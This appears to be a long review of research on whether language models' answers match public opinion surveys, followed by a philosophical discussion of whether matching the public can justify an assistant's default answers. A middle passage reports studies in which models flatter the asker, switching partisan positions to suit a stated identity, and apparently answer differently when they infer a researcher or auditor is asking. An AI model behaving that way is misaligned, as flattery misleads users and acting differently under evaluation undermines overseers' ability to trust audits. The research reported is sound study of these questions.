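The random model uses no information about the death penalty or public opinion, yet it scores higher than a model that always gives the public's most common answer. This happens because the score depends on how widely a model spreads its answers as well as on which way it leans. A model that gives everyone the same reply loses points even if most people agree with that reply, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean 83% agreement.

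Random guessing can also score high on real questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy. Giving every option an equal share produced an average distance of 0.582 from the real answers, which converts to a score of about 0.81. That leaves only 0.19 between random guessing and a perfect match, so a score means little without the random baseline beside it.

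### What the 2023 study found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. All 60 demographic groups in the study had opinions closer to the general public's than any of the models did. Most of the models' opinions were about as far from the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' are from each other on climate change.

Some of the models had gone through human-feedback training, in which people rate a model's replies and the developer trains it to write replies that get higher ratings. OpenAI's models with this training matched liberal, educated and wealthier respondents better than other people. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The later text-davinci-003, which had it, scored 0.721 and 0.661. The later model was further from both groups, and the gap between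 them opened because its score fell less with liberals, although researchers often describe the result as a move toward the better-matched groups.

The likely reason is that text-davinci-003 had almost stopped spreading its probability across the answer options, typically putting more than 99% on one. It put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, a level no real group of Democrats would match. When the researchers exaggerated each group's most common answer, the model's answers matched those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates well. On religion, though, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

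The researchers called OpinionQA a probe for understanding models, and warned developers against simply training for a higher score.

### The bias toward option A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) doubted that the method measured opinions at all. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The labels and order of the options biased every model's answers, most obviously toward whichever option was labeled A.

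To remove this bias, they asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. The answers of models without instruction training were then spread almost perfectly evenly across the options, as one would expect from a model that picks A regardless of its content, because shuffling puts every answer at A equally often. Models with instruction training varied more from question to question, but their answers still weren't close to people's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

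If a model answers almost at random, it will seem to represent whichever groups have the most evenly divided opinions. In the Pew surveys, those groups included moderates and people on low incomes. The 2023 study had found both to be among the groups closest to models without human-feedback training, but that match might largely be due to how evenly divided their opinions were.

The census questions are an odd test because they ask about things like sex, health insurance and recent births. A model has no true answer to these, so an even split is not surprising. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with OpinionQA's questions and international opinion surveys. Although Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options and reported that their results held up, shuffling greatly changed which models looked most representative in the later study.

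### Does the criticism still hold?

Order effects have shrunk but not disappeared. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an answer's full text instead of its number, often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

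Newer models are less biased by the order of the options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports how often a Claude, a Gemini and a GPT model chose the option in each position when the order was random. On questions about escalation with five options, each position got between 18% and 22% of the answers, close to the 20% expected from an unbiased model. On one set of two-option questions, GPT chose the second option 62% of the time and Claude 55%, while Gemini split evenly. On another two-option set, all three split evenly.

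The order of the options hardly affects answers to questions that have a correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 law-school admission questions right with the options in their original order and 98.7% after shuffling. Order probably matters most when a model has no firm answer, which is common on contested questions. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that neither warning a model that the options are in random order nor having it reason first removes the bias. Researchers who see only a model's text still have to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the results.

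The claim about near-random answers applies less well to current chat models, which usually have the opposite problem. Like text-davinci-003, they give one answer nearly every time. But a similarity score can still reflect a habit of answering rather than shared opinions. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 voted on 5,555 United Nations resolutions and supported 97.3% of them. It most resembled Timor-Leste, with 98% agreement, probably because both vote yes a lot.

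### Probabilities, samples and stated percentages

Researchers can get a distribution out of a model in three ways, and the results can differ enormously.

OpinionQA uses token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the letters that label the answer options. Another method is to ask the same question many times, often with a different persona (a description of an imaginary respondent) each time, and count the answers. Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. Only the first two methods show how the model itself tends to answer. The percentages are estimates of other people's answers, which can differ from the model's own, just as an opponent of the death penalty might correctly guess that most of the public supports it.

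In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

They found the same split with real opinions. They had GPT-4o answer 20 OpinionQA questions as imaginary respondents, repeating each question 50 times per respondent. For 57% of the respondent-question pairs, its answer never changed. Across 100 questions, they compared its answers with Pew's using total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The error was 0.46 when they added up the answers of 100 imaginary respondents, but 0.22 when they asked for percentages directly. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers published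 every stage of its training, the error on artificial targets rose at each stage after the initial training on text, from 0.24 to 0.44. This suggests that the collapse onto one option comes at least partly from turning a raw model into an assistant.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier found the same advantage for stated percentages in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking the model for a distribution was more accurate than collecting individual answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. People aren't especially good at estimating distributions either. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), human guessers had an average error of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4.

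A model can estimate public opinion accurately in percentages and still choose a different answer when it responds. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict the answers of people in particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. On those questions, a researcher who scored the stated percentages would credit the model with an answer it wouldn't normally give.

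The choice of method also matters for defaults. An assistant that reports what the public thinks needs accurate percentages, which current models can often supply. A distributionally pluralist assistant would have to vary its own answers in the same proportions as the public's, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary chat models can't do this without help. A developer could instead have the model state the percentages and have separate software use them to pick an answer at random.

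### Scores for newer models

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an OpinionQA test of GPT-4.1 using token probabilities. The model scored 0.709 for alignment with Democrats and 0.662 for alignment with Republicans. These scores are close to those of text-davinci-003, and GPT-4.1 leans toward Democrats as that model did.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,540 Pew questions. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

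They then took the 500 most partisan questions and added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. When the researchers gave no identity and asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The models also picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time as the one this person wanted to hear.

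Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure a model's tendency to tailor its answers to the auditor. The lean is still real, since it appears when nobody has stated a view, which is when a default applies. But someone asking about the death penalty on their phone doesn't look much like a pollster, so they may get a different answer, though it's hard to say how different. The Princeton audit found only a small shift when ChatGPT had to rely on a user's history, which is a much weaker signal than the user stating their party loyalty.

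Models score far better when they state percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were an average distance of 0.267 from the real answers. This converts to a score of about 0.91, compared with 0.81 for giving every answer an equal share. The smaller Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored about 0.88 when it estimated percentages but only 0.79, slightly worse than random, when it answered as individual people.

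*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports how closely Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated European groups' answers to recent opinion surveys. The total variation distance was about 0.06, which means about 6% of the estimated answers would have to change to match the survey results. This accuracy may be partly because the models returned the national figure for 14–20% of the group differences.

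A recent model can still do badly when asked to answer as individual survey respondents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered as 640 different personas. On seven questions, the share of personas choosing a given answer differed from the real population's share by an average of 31 percentage points. In a US version of the test, 97–100% of the personas gave the same answer on three of five questions. Whether a model is found to reflect public opinion therefore depends on how the researchers asked.

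### Right overall, wrong for every group

An assistant can score perfectly for the whole population but fail completely for the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups and a question with two answers.

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
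| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the whole population exactly, so its overall alignment score is 1. Its score for each group is 0.4, because it reverses each group's opinions. The error would show only if an assistant adapted its answers to its users, and it would then give most people in both groups an answer they reject.

Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, but real models come close to it. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested models on up to 687 demographic groups from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They defined the groups by details such as country, age and education, and used questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They measured accuracy much as OpinionQA does, by the average distance between the model's answers and each group's. They also measured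 structure, which is high when groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model's answers.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy score was about 0.83 and the median structure score only about 0.06, where 1 is perfect. The models were almost entirely wrong about where groups differed. Most of the combinations involved fairly small open models, though the study also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Training models on survey answers from Germany or Mexico didn't help on average. Training on Mexican answers brought the models' answers closer to the Mexican average but didn't help them capture differences among Mexicans.

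Models also get the direction of group differences right more often when they estimate a group's answers than when they role-play its members. In the European study, when Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 gave an estimate for a group that differed from the national figure, the direction of the difference was right 87–88% of the time. In the simulated-citizens study, where six models answered as personas, none got the direction right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons.

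### Countries and languages

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They used Jensen-Shannon distance, which doesn't depend on the order of the answer options, so their scores aren't comparable with OpinionQA's.

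A study of one Anthropic model found that its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Its answers could also be far from those of all these groups. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

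Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's opinions, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when answering as a Russian. About 31% of Russians in the survey gave that answer. When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were not most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

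A later study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), got a different result for language. It compared models with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions. Asking in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. GPT-5's score for China, for example, rose from 0.835 in English to 0.860 in Chinese, though its score for Germany fell very slightly in German. The models were newer, but the study also used the survey's official translations and asked the models to state percentages, so it isn't clear which change explains the different result.

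GPT-5 had the highest average score in that study, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt, and it wasn't especially close to China. Mongolia was also near the top, so the amount of English and Spanish text online may not explain these differences.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues returned to this puzzle with OLMo-3.1, a model that had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia ranked second out of 66, which the researchers attribute to its nearly even spread of answers. The models' stated percentages were more evenly spread than real opinion, so they matched a country whose opinions are evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and it also applies to this newer method, which was supposed to be better. Low scores for countries such as Egypt may likewise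 be partly due to strong agreement among people there.

One partial remedy is to compare the model with a human baseline. The 2025 study did this by calculating how close the worldwide average answer was to each country's. DeepSeek-R1's answers looked close to those of Chile and Mongolia, but the worldwide average was even closer to both.

Even within one country, the language of a question can change a model's default answer. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, using the government's texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 was consistent across the four languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model was consistent only 50% of the time.

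### From multiple choice to conversation

People don't normally ask an assistant to reply with a single letter. When they ask an open-ended question about the death penalty, most companies' rules call for an answer that sets out several views, which is not an option in OpinionQA. GPT wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish writing test, but Bruinsma and colleagues found that its ranking of the proposals from most to least supported correlated at 0.77 with the other models' rankings. GPT apparently shares much of their leaning but shows less of it when it can hedge. A forced choice would remove the hedging that makes up its default.

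Models may also recognize a survey question as a test and answer it differently. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) raises this risk for closed questions. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study often cited the multiple-choice format as their reason for thinking that a researcher was asking.

Even a small change in the type of question can change the result. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and they generally agreed most with parties on the left. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real referendums, and most of them agreed more with parties in the center. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, although eight models are too few to be sure. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, opposing progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, so its answers look more like caution about change than ideology. In both tests, the models still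 had to pick from fixed options without explaining their choices.

There is some evidence that differences between models persist in conversation. Aldahoul and Ibrahim collected 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT and put the users' opening questions to five models from other companies. AI judges compared the replies without being told which model had written them, and the ideological differences from the structured tests appeared again. This supports using surveys to compare models, but it doesn't establish that a model's survey score describes how close its conversational answers are to the public's.

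Grief-Albert and colleagues came closer to testing that. They let models answer Pew's questions in their own words, without seeing the options, and had an AI judge match each reply to one of the survey's answers. The judge's agreement with a human expert was reasonable but far from perfect (0.66 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). But the models were answering as survey respondents, who are supposed to have opinions. An assistant's even-handed reply about the death penalty doesn't belong anywhere between "strongly favor" and "strongly oppose", so a judge that had to place it there would be inventing a position for the assistant.

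## Whether matching public opinion can justify a default

An alignment score measures how closely an assistant's answers match the public's, but not whether they should match. Real surveys have faults that would complicate the argument, so suppose for now that everyone in the reference population answered a survey honestly and understood the question in the same way. Should the assistant take its default from the result?

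### The case for matching

A few unelected companies decide what millions of people hear when they ask an AI assistant about the death penalty. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) traces this complaint to the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Baum cites, argued that an AI's programmers have no automatic right to a bigger say than anyone else. A perfect survey would count a programmer's opinion once, the same as the opinion of someone who has never used a chatbot.

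In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) adds that people hold reasonable but conflicting moral beliefs. Even someone who had discovered the true morality could not persuade everyone else of it with evidence and argument. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

Developers can also use a survey to check their own leanings. People who share a model's leanings may not notice them, and a company that judges each question separately can find a reason for the answer it already prefers. Promising to follow a named survey makes this harder. Outsiders can also check that promise more easily than a claim that the assistant is fair. For example, a journalist with access to the assistant and the survey results could check whether the two differ by more than five percentage points. None of the companies' published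 rules sets a standard this definite.

Still, a survey lacks some of what people value in voting. According to Gabriel, voting treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they chose, and shows that they have actively endorsed the result. A survey also treats people as equals, but someone who tells a pollster that they support executions has not agreed that an assistant should recommend executions to their neighbors, and may want it to stay out of the argument. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans rate political answers, both Democrats and Republicans liked neutral ones best. A developer could ask the public how an assistant should answer, but that is a different question from whether they support the death penalty.

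### Three defaults from one survey

Suppose 60% of the public would keep the death penalty and 40% would abolish it, and a million people ask an assistant which side is right. A developer who wants the assistant to match public opinion could choose any of three defaults.

| Default | What the million people hear |
|---|---|
| Sample from the public's answers | 600,000 hear "keep it" and 400,000 hear "abolish it" |
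| Give the majority's answer | All hear "keep it" |
| Report the shares | All hear that 60% would keep it and 40% would abolish it |

Wagner and Abend (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Express Your Doubts*, using a coin biased toward heads. A model imitating the coin should say "heads" as often as the coin lands heads. A model predicting the next toss should always say "heads", the likelier result. A model describing the coin should state the probability of heads. An ideal answer for one task can be wrong for another, so "match the distribution" is an incomplete instruction.

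**Sampling**, or distributional pluralism, draws each answer at random in proportion to public support, so no single view is given to everyone. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer leaves out considerations from one side. But each user still hears only one answer, and a married couple who ask the same question may get opposite recommendations purely by chance. Some users would also get very rare opinions. For example, if 1% of the public wanted to execute shoplifters, about 10,000 of every million people who asked would hear that recommendation.

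Sampling is also worse than the majority rule at giving people the answer they already hold. If the people who ask are typical of the public, the chance that a sampled answer agrees with the asker is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

while the majority's answer agrees with 60% of them. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an assistant has no duty to agree with people, but it shows that sampling is fair only in total. An assistant that presented both sides and randomized which came first would get much of the same fairness without running a lottery over recommendations.

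Giving everyone the majority's answer is at least consistent, and elections work this way. But unlike an election, which has to produce one government, an assistant doesn't have to produce one opinion. The rule is also fragile, since a fall in support from 50.1% to 49.9% would reverse the answer for all one million people.

On many questions, there isn't much of a majority to follow. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each question in GlobalOpinionQA with each country where people had answered it, giving 28,763 pairs across 131 countries. In 56.8% of them, no answer had more than 60% support. In a subset about health and the environment, the figure was 41.8%. Some of these pairs still have a majority, such as a 55–45 split, and questions with many options are less likely to produce a majority. But in more than half of all pairs, an assistant that repeated the most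 popular answer would give one that at least 40% of respondents hadn't chosen.

With three or more options, the developer also needs a rule for picking the winner. Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

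| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B has the most first choices, nine. If C drops out for having the fewest and its voters move to their second choices, A beats B 12 to 11. If each first choice is worth two points and each second choice one, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so comparing the options in pairs produces no overall winner.

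The points system is called the Borda count, and Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard ways of training models on human feedback use it implicitly. Developers may therefore be applying a voting rule they never consciously chose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews this research and finds that, under some conditions, alignment methods provably violate properties that a good voting rule should have.

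One of these properties is that adding a near-duplicate option should not change which kind of option wins. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between them, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. In the same way, a survey with two versions of "keep the death penalty" and one of "abolish it" could make "abolish it" the most popular answer even if most respondents want to keep the death penalty.

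**Reporting the shares** needs no rule for choosing one opinion over the others, and it gives everyone the same true answer. It is also the most practical of the three, since current models are much better at stating percentages than at varying their own answers to match them. Its main weakness is that it tells users what other people think when they asked what their country should do. The percentages could also encourage someone to join the larger side just because it is larger. They make more sense as part of an answer than as the whole answer.

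Reporting public opinion also requires less justification than the other two defaults. An assistant can say that 60% of the public supports executions without implying that executions are right, but one that recommends executions because of that support needs a reason to rely on it.

### Popular views can be wrong

Gabriel argues that what people believe cannot settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Earlier societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may be doing so too, so Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. In a society where most people approved of slavery, an assistant that gave the majority's answer would have defended it.

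A supporter of matching can reply that the aim is fairness, not moral truth. Gabriel agrees that the central task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. But Gabriel's proposed tests for such principles don't clearly favor matching. One test is whether there is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Opponents of the death penalty are unlikely to support a rule under which the assistant tells everyone that the penalty should be kept, but people on both sides might accept a rule under which it explains the arguments for and against.

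Another of Gabriel's tests comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would belong to the 60% or the 40% would probably want a rule that presented their view either way. Giving the majority's answer fails that test, and sampling passes it only across the whole population, not in any single conversation. Fairness is the best defense of matching, but it seems to favor presenting several views.

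A different defense is that crowds are often right. Condorcet's jury theorem makes this precise. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them is more likely to be right than one voter alone. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. An assistant should give the evidence when it can supply a correct answer, but on other questions people disagree about what being right would mean. Baum makes the related point that anyone who claims a crowd gets better results must first choose a standard of "better", and using the crowd's own opinion as that standard would be circular.

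### Delegates and trustees

Even a perfect survey records only what people think now, and some of them may have barely thought about the question. An assistant might serve them better by working out what is good for them. Political theorists describe this choice as one between a delegate, who does what the voters want, and a trustee, who uses their own judgment about the voters' interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774, arguing that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

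Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each of the two companies. They had GPT-4o write 100 biographies of imaginary Americans, and the models then voted for these people on policies. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much the person would benefit from a yes vote and from a no vote, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it did this for six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the estimates as

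U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the benefit in the first five years, u₅ is the benefit in the last five, and α is a number from 0 to 1. The trustee voted for whichever side had the higher total. With α near 1, benefits decades away counted almost as much as immediate ones. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term estimate.

The researchers also asked each model for its own yes-or-no position, without giving it a biography. They then compared that position with the votes on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage. The trustee figures below weight long-term interests heavily.

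| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's own position | Trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% under delegates to 92% under trustees. Imaginary Republicans' votes on contested policies changed the most, matching the models' positions 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. The match rate fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

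Trustees did better on policies where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% under delegates to nearly 100% under trustees, which matched the expert view. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its trustee votes on genetically modified food and tariffs depended on how the policy was worded.

The models are old and none of the voters was real, so nobody can say whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. The comparison is also partly circular, because the model that estimated how immigration would affect each person had its own position on immigration. This circularity is the practical danger, since a developer who lets a model correct uninformed opinions on contested questions may bring back the model's leanings, which matching was supposed to keep out. An assistant doesn't need to act as a trustee to gain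 the trustees' advantage on expert questions, because it can report the evidence when someone asks about carbon emissions.

Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum doubts that this would be neutral or always an improvement. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully to the view that having children is wrong, which would lead to human extinction if everyone acted on it, and Baum thinks most people's unreflective view is better. Designers would also have to decide whether the imagined people reflect alone or in a group, and for how long. A less speculative option is to give real people information and let them deliberate before asking for their opinions.

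### Who counts as the public

Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider everyone an AI system affects. For a question about the death penalty, that could include the country's adults, prisoners, victims' families, and the assistant's users, including those in other countries. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) add local communities, experts and historically marginalized groups to the possible populations. They argue that choosing and weighting a population is a policy decision that can't be settled with statistics.

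This decision can reverse the result of a perfect survey. A population's share is the sum of its groups' shares, each multiplied by the group's weight:

share in the population = w₁ × share in group 1 + w₂ × share in group 2 + …

Suppose 40% of adults under 45 would keep the death penalty, compared with 65% of older adults, and that each group is half of the adult population. Support among all adults is then 52.5%. If the assistant's users are 80% under 45, support among users is

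0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 65% = 45%

so a developer who follows citizens gets a majority for keeping it, and one who follows users gets a majority for abolishing it.

Countries raise the same problem. If 70% of people in a country of 10 million and 40% in a country of 90 million would keep the death penalty, support is 43% when each person counts equally and 55% when each country does. A developer could give each country its own default, but Gabriel points out that a technology used worldwide may be hard to divide by country, and that some practices are oppressive even where most people support them. Conitzer and colleagues also consider separate AI systems for groups that disagree strongly. This might suit groups that can act independently, but it could divide them unnecessarily.

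Baum calls the question of whose views count "standing", and argues that designers can't use a survey to settle it, because someone must first decide who takes part. For example, women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. About a quarter of the world's people were under 15 when Baum wrote. Surveys of adults leave them out, and no survey can include future generations.

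A developer who never chooses a population whose opinions the assistant should match may still end up matching one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it and began to produce obscenities because a vocal minority kept teaching it to. In effect, people who wrote to Tay more often had more influence over what it said.

The best reply to these objections is that every democracy has had to decide who votes, and people don't usually conclude that elections are pointless. A developer who names a population in advance makes one visible choice, which critics can attack, instead of a separate hidden choice on every question. Baum concedes that following society's views can reduce how much designers impose their own. This advantage is real but limited. Someone who asks why the assistant favors executions would learn that a majority of adults does, but could still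 reasonably ask why the developer counted those adults and not others.

Designers also have to choose what to measure. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would hurry, while one that followed her view of how she ought to drive would save energy. Either could be taken to reflect her real view. Similarly, some people may support the death penalty in principle but vote against it in a referendum because they distrust the courts. A perfect survey could record both answers, but the developer would still have to decide which one to use.

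### Majorities that contradict each other

So far, each question has stood alone, but users ask several in a row and expect the answers to fit together. Suppose the public consists of three equal blocs with these views on the budget:

| | Raise spending | Do not raise taxes | Do not enlarge the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1: spend and borrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bloc 2: spend and tax | Yes | No | Yes |
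| Bloc 3: hold spending down | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole public | 67% yes | 67% yes | 67% yes |

Each bloc's views are consistent, and two thirds of the public supports each claim. But if the government has no other source of money, it can't raise spending without raising taxes or enlarging the deficit. An assistant that gave the majority's answer to all three questions would recommend an impossible budget that no bloc supports.

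This is an example of a problem in judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine people's yes-or-no judgments on connected claims. The philosopher Christian List explains in an introduction to the subject that majority voting can't guarantee consistent collective judgments once a decision passes a certain level of complexity. The results can be inconsistent even when the voters are clear-headed and well informed, so a better survey wouldn't help.

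Sampling has the same trouble. If the assistant sampled each answer independently, it would give all three majority answers with probability

(2/3)³ = 8/27

or about 30% of the time. Only 12 times in 27 would its three answers match those of any bloc. It could instead pick a bloc at random at the start and keep to that bloc's views, but it would then be a consistent partisan for the whole conversation.

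A developer could also take two majority answers and derive the third, but its choice of which two to use would determine the policy. Using the answers on spending and taxes leads to a larger deficit, using those on spending and the deficit leads to higher taxes, and using those on taxes and the deficit rules out the extra spending.

Reporting the shares doesn't have this problem. The assistant can truthfully say that two thirds support each claim, and add that it is a different two thirds each time and that the three claims can't all be met. Describing the three blocs would be better still, because it would show users that the disagreement is about what to give up, which separate percentages on taxes, spending and the deficit would hide.

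### Opinion that the assistant helped to make

An assistant that changes minds also changes the surveys it is supposed to match. Let s be the share of the public that would keep the death penalty, and q the share of the assistant's answers that favor keeping it. If everyone asks once a year and a fraction e of them adopt the answer they hear, the next year's share is

s′ = (1 − e)s + eq

Opinion therefore moves toward the assistant's answers, whether or not those answers matched opinion to begin with. Suppose s is 60%, the assistant's answers are split 50–50, and e is 5%. After ten years, public support has fallen to 56%. The gap between the assistant and the public has shrunk from ten points to six, so the assistant seems to represent people better even though nobody has changed it. If it had given everyone the majority's answer, support would have risen to 76%, and that answer would seem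 to have a stronger mandate.

The 5% is invented and probably much too high. In the experiments described earlier, covert argument barely moved opinion, and most of the effect of open persuasion faded within months. People also hear from friends, political parties and newspapers. The model does give one argument for sampling, because answers that match public opinion exactly (q = s) leave it unchanged. But if the survey is a few years old, the model predicts that those answers will pull people back toward what the public used to think.

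Defenders of matching can point out that schools, churches and the press have always shaped opinion, and democracies count votes anyway. But people don't treat a close match between a newspaper's editorials and its readers' views as proof that the newspaper is fair. Developers could reduce the problem of assistants influencing the opinions they are meant to match by keeping an older survey for comparison, or by checking whether opinion changes differently among people who rarely use assistants, though those people are likely to differ in other ways.

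Somebody could also exploit the loop deliberately. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people who want to control an AI that follows society's values could change the society, in extreme cases through fertility policy or genocide. Baum proposes using ethics to judge which attempts to change values are acceptable, and governance to counter those that aren't.

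Changing people's answers is easier than changing their values. Even a perfect survey relies on honest answers, and one that controlled a popular assistant would give people a new reason to answer dishonestly. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate a reply from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so their honest ratings average 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. Using the median removes the incentive in this case, since it stays at 6 either way, but many questions don't have numerical answers.

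### Target, guide or audit

These objections are strongest against using a survey as a **target**, where the share of the public holding each view determines which answer the assistant gives. Whether the assistant samples answers in proportion to those shares or always gives the majority's answer, the method offers a user no good reason to accept a recommendation and can produce contradictions. The shares are the right answer to a question about what the public thinks, but not to one about what the country should do.

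A survey helps a developer decide which views an answer should include. If 40% of the public would abolish the death penalty, an answer that omits the case for abolition has a serious gap, whether or not that case is correct. Conitzer and colleagues describe voting rules for selecting a few answers that together represent the voters. The assistant could combine these into one reply. Such a rule should treat near-duplicates as one view, or three versions of the case for the death penalty might be the only answers selected.

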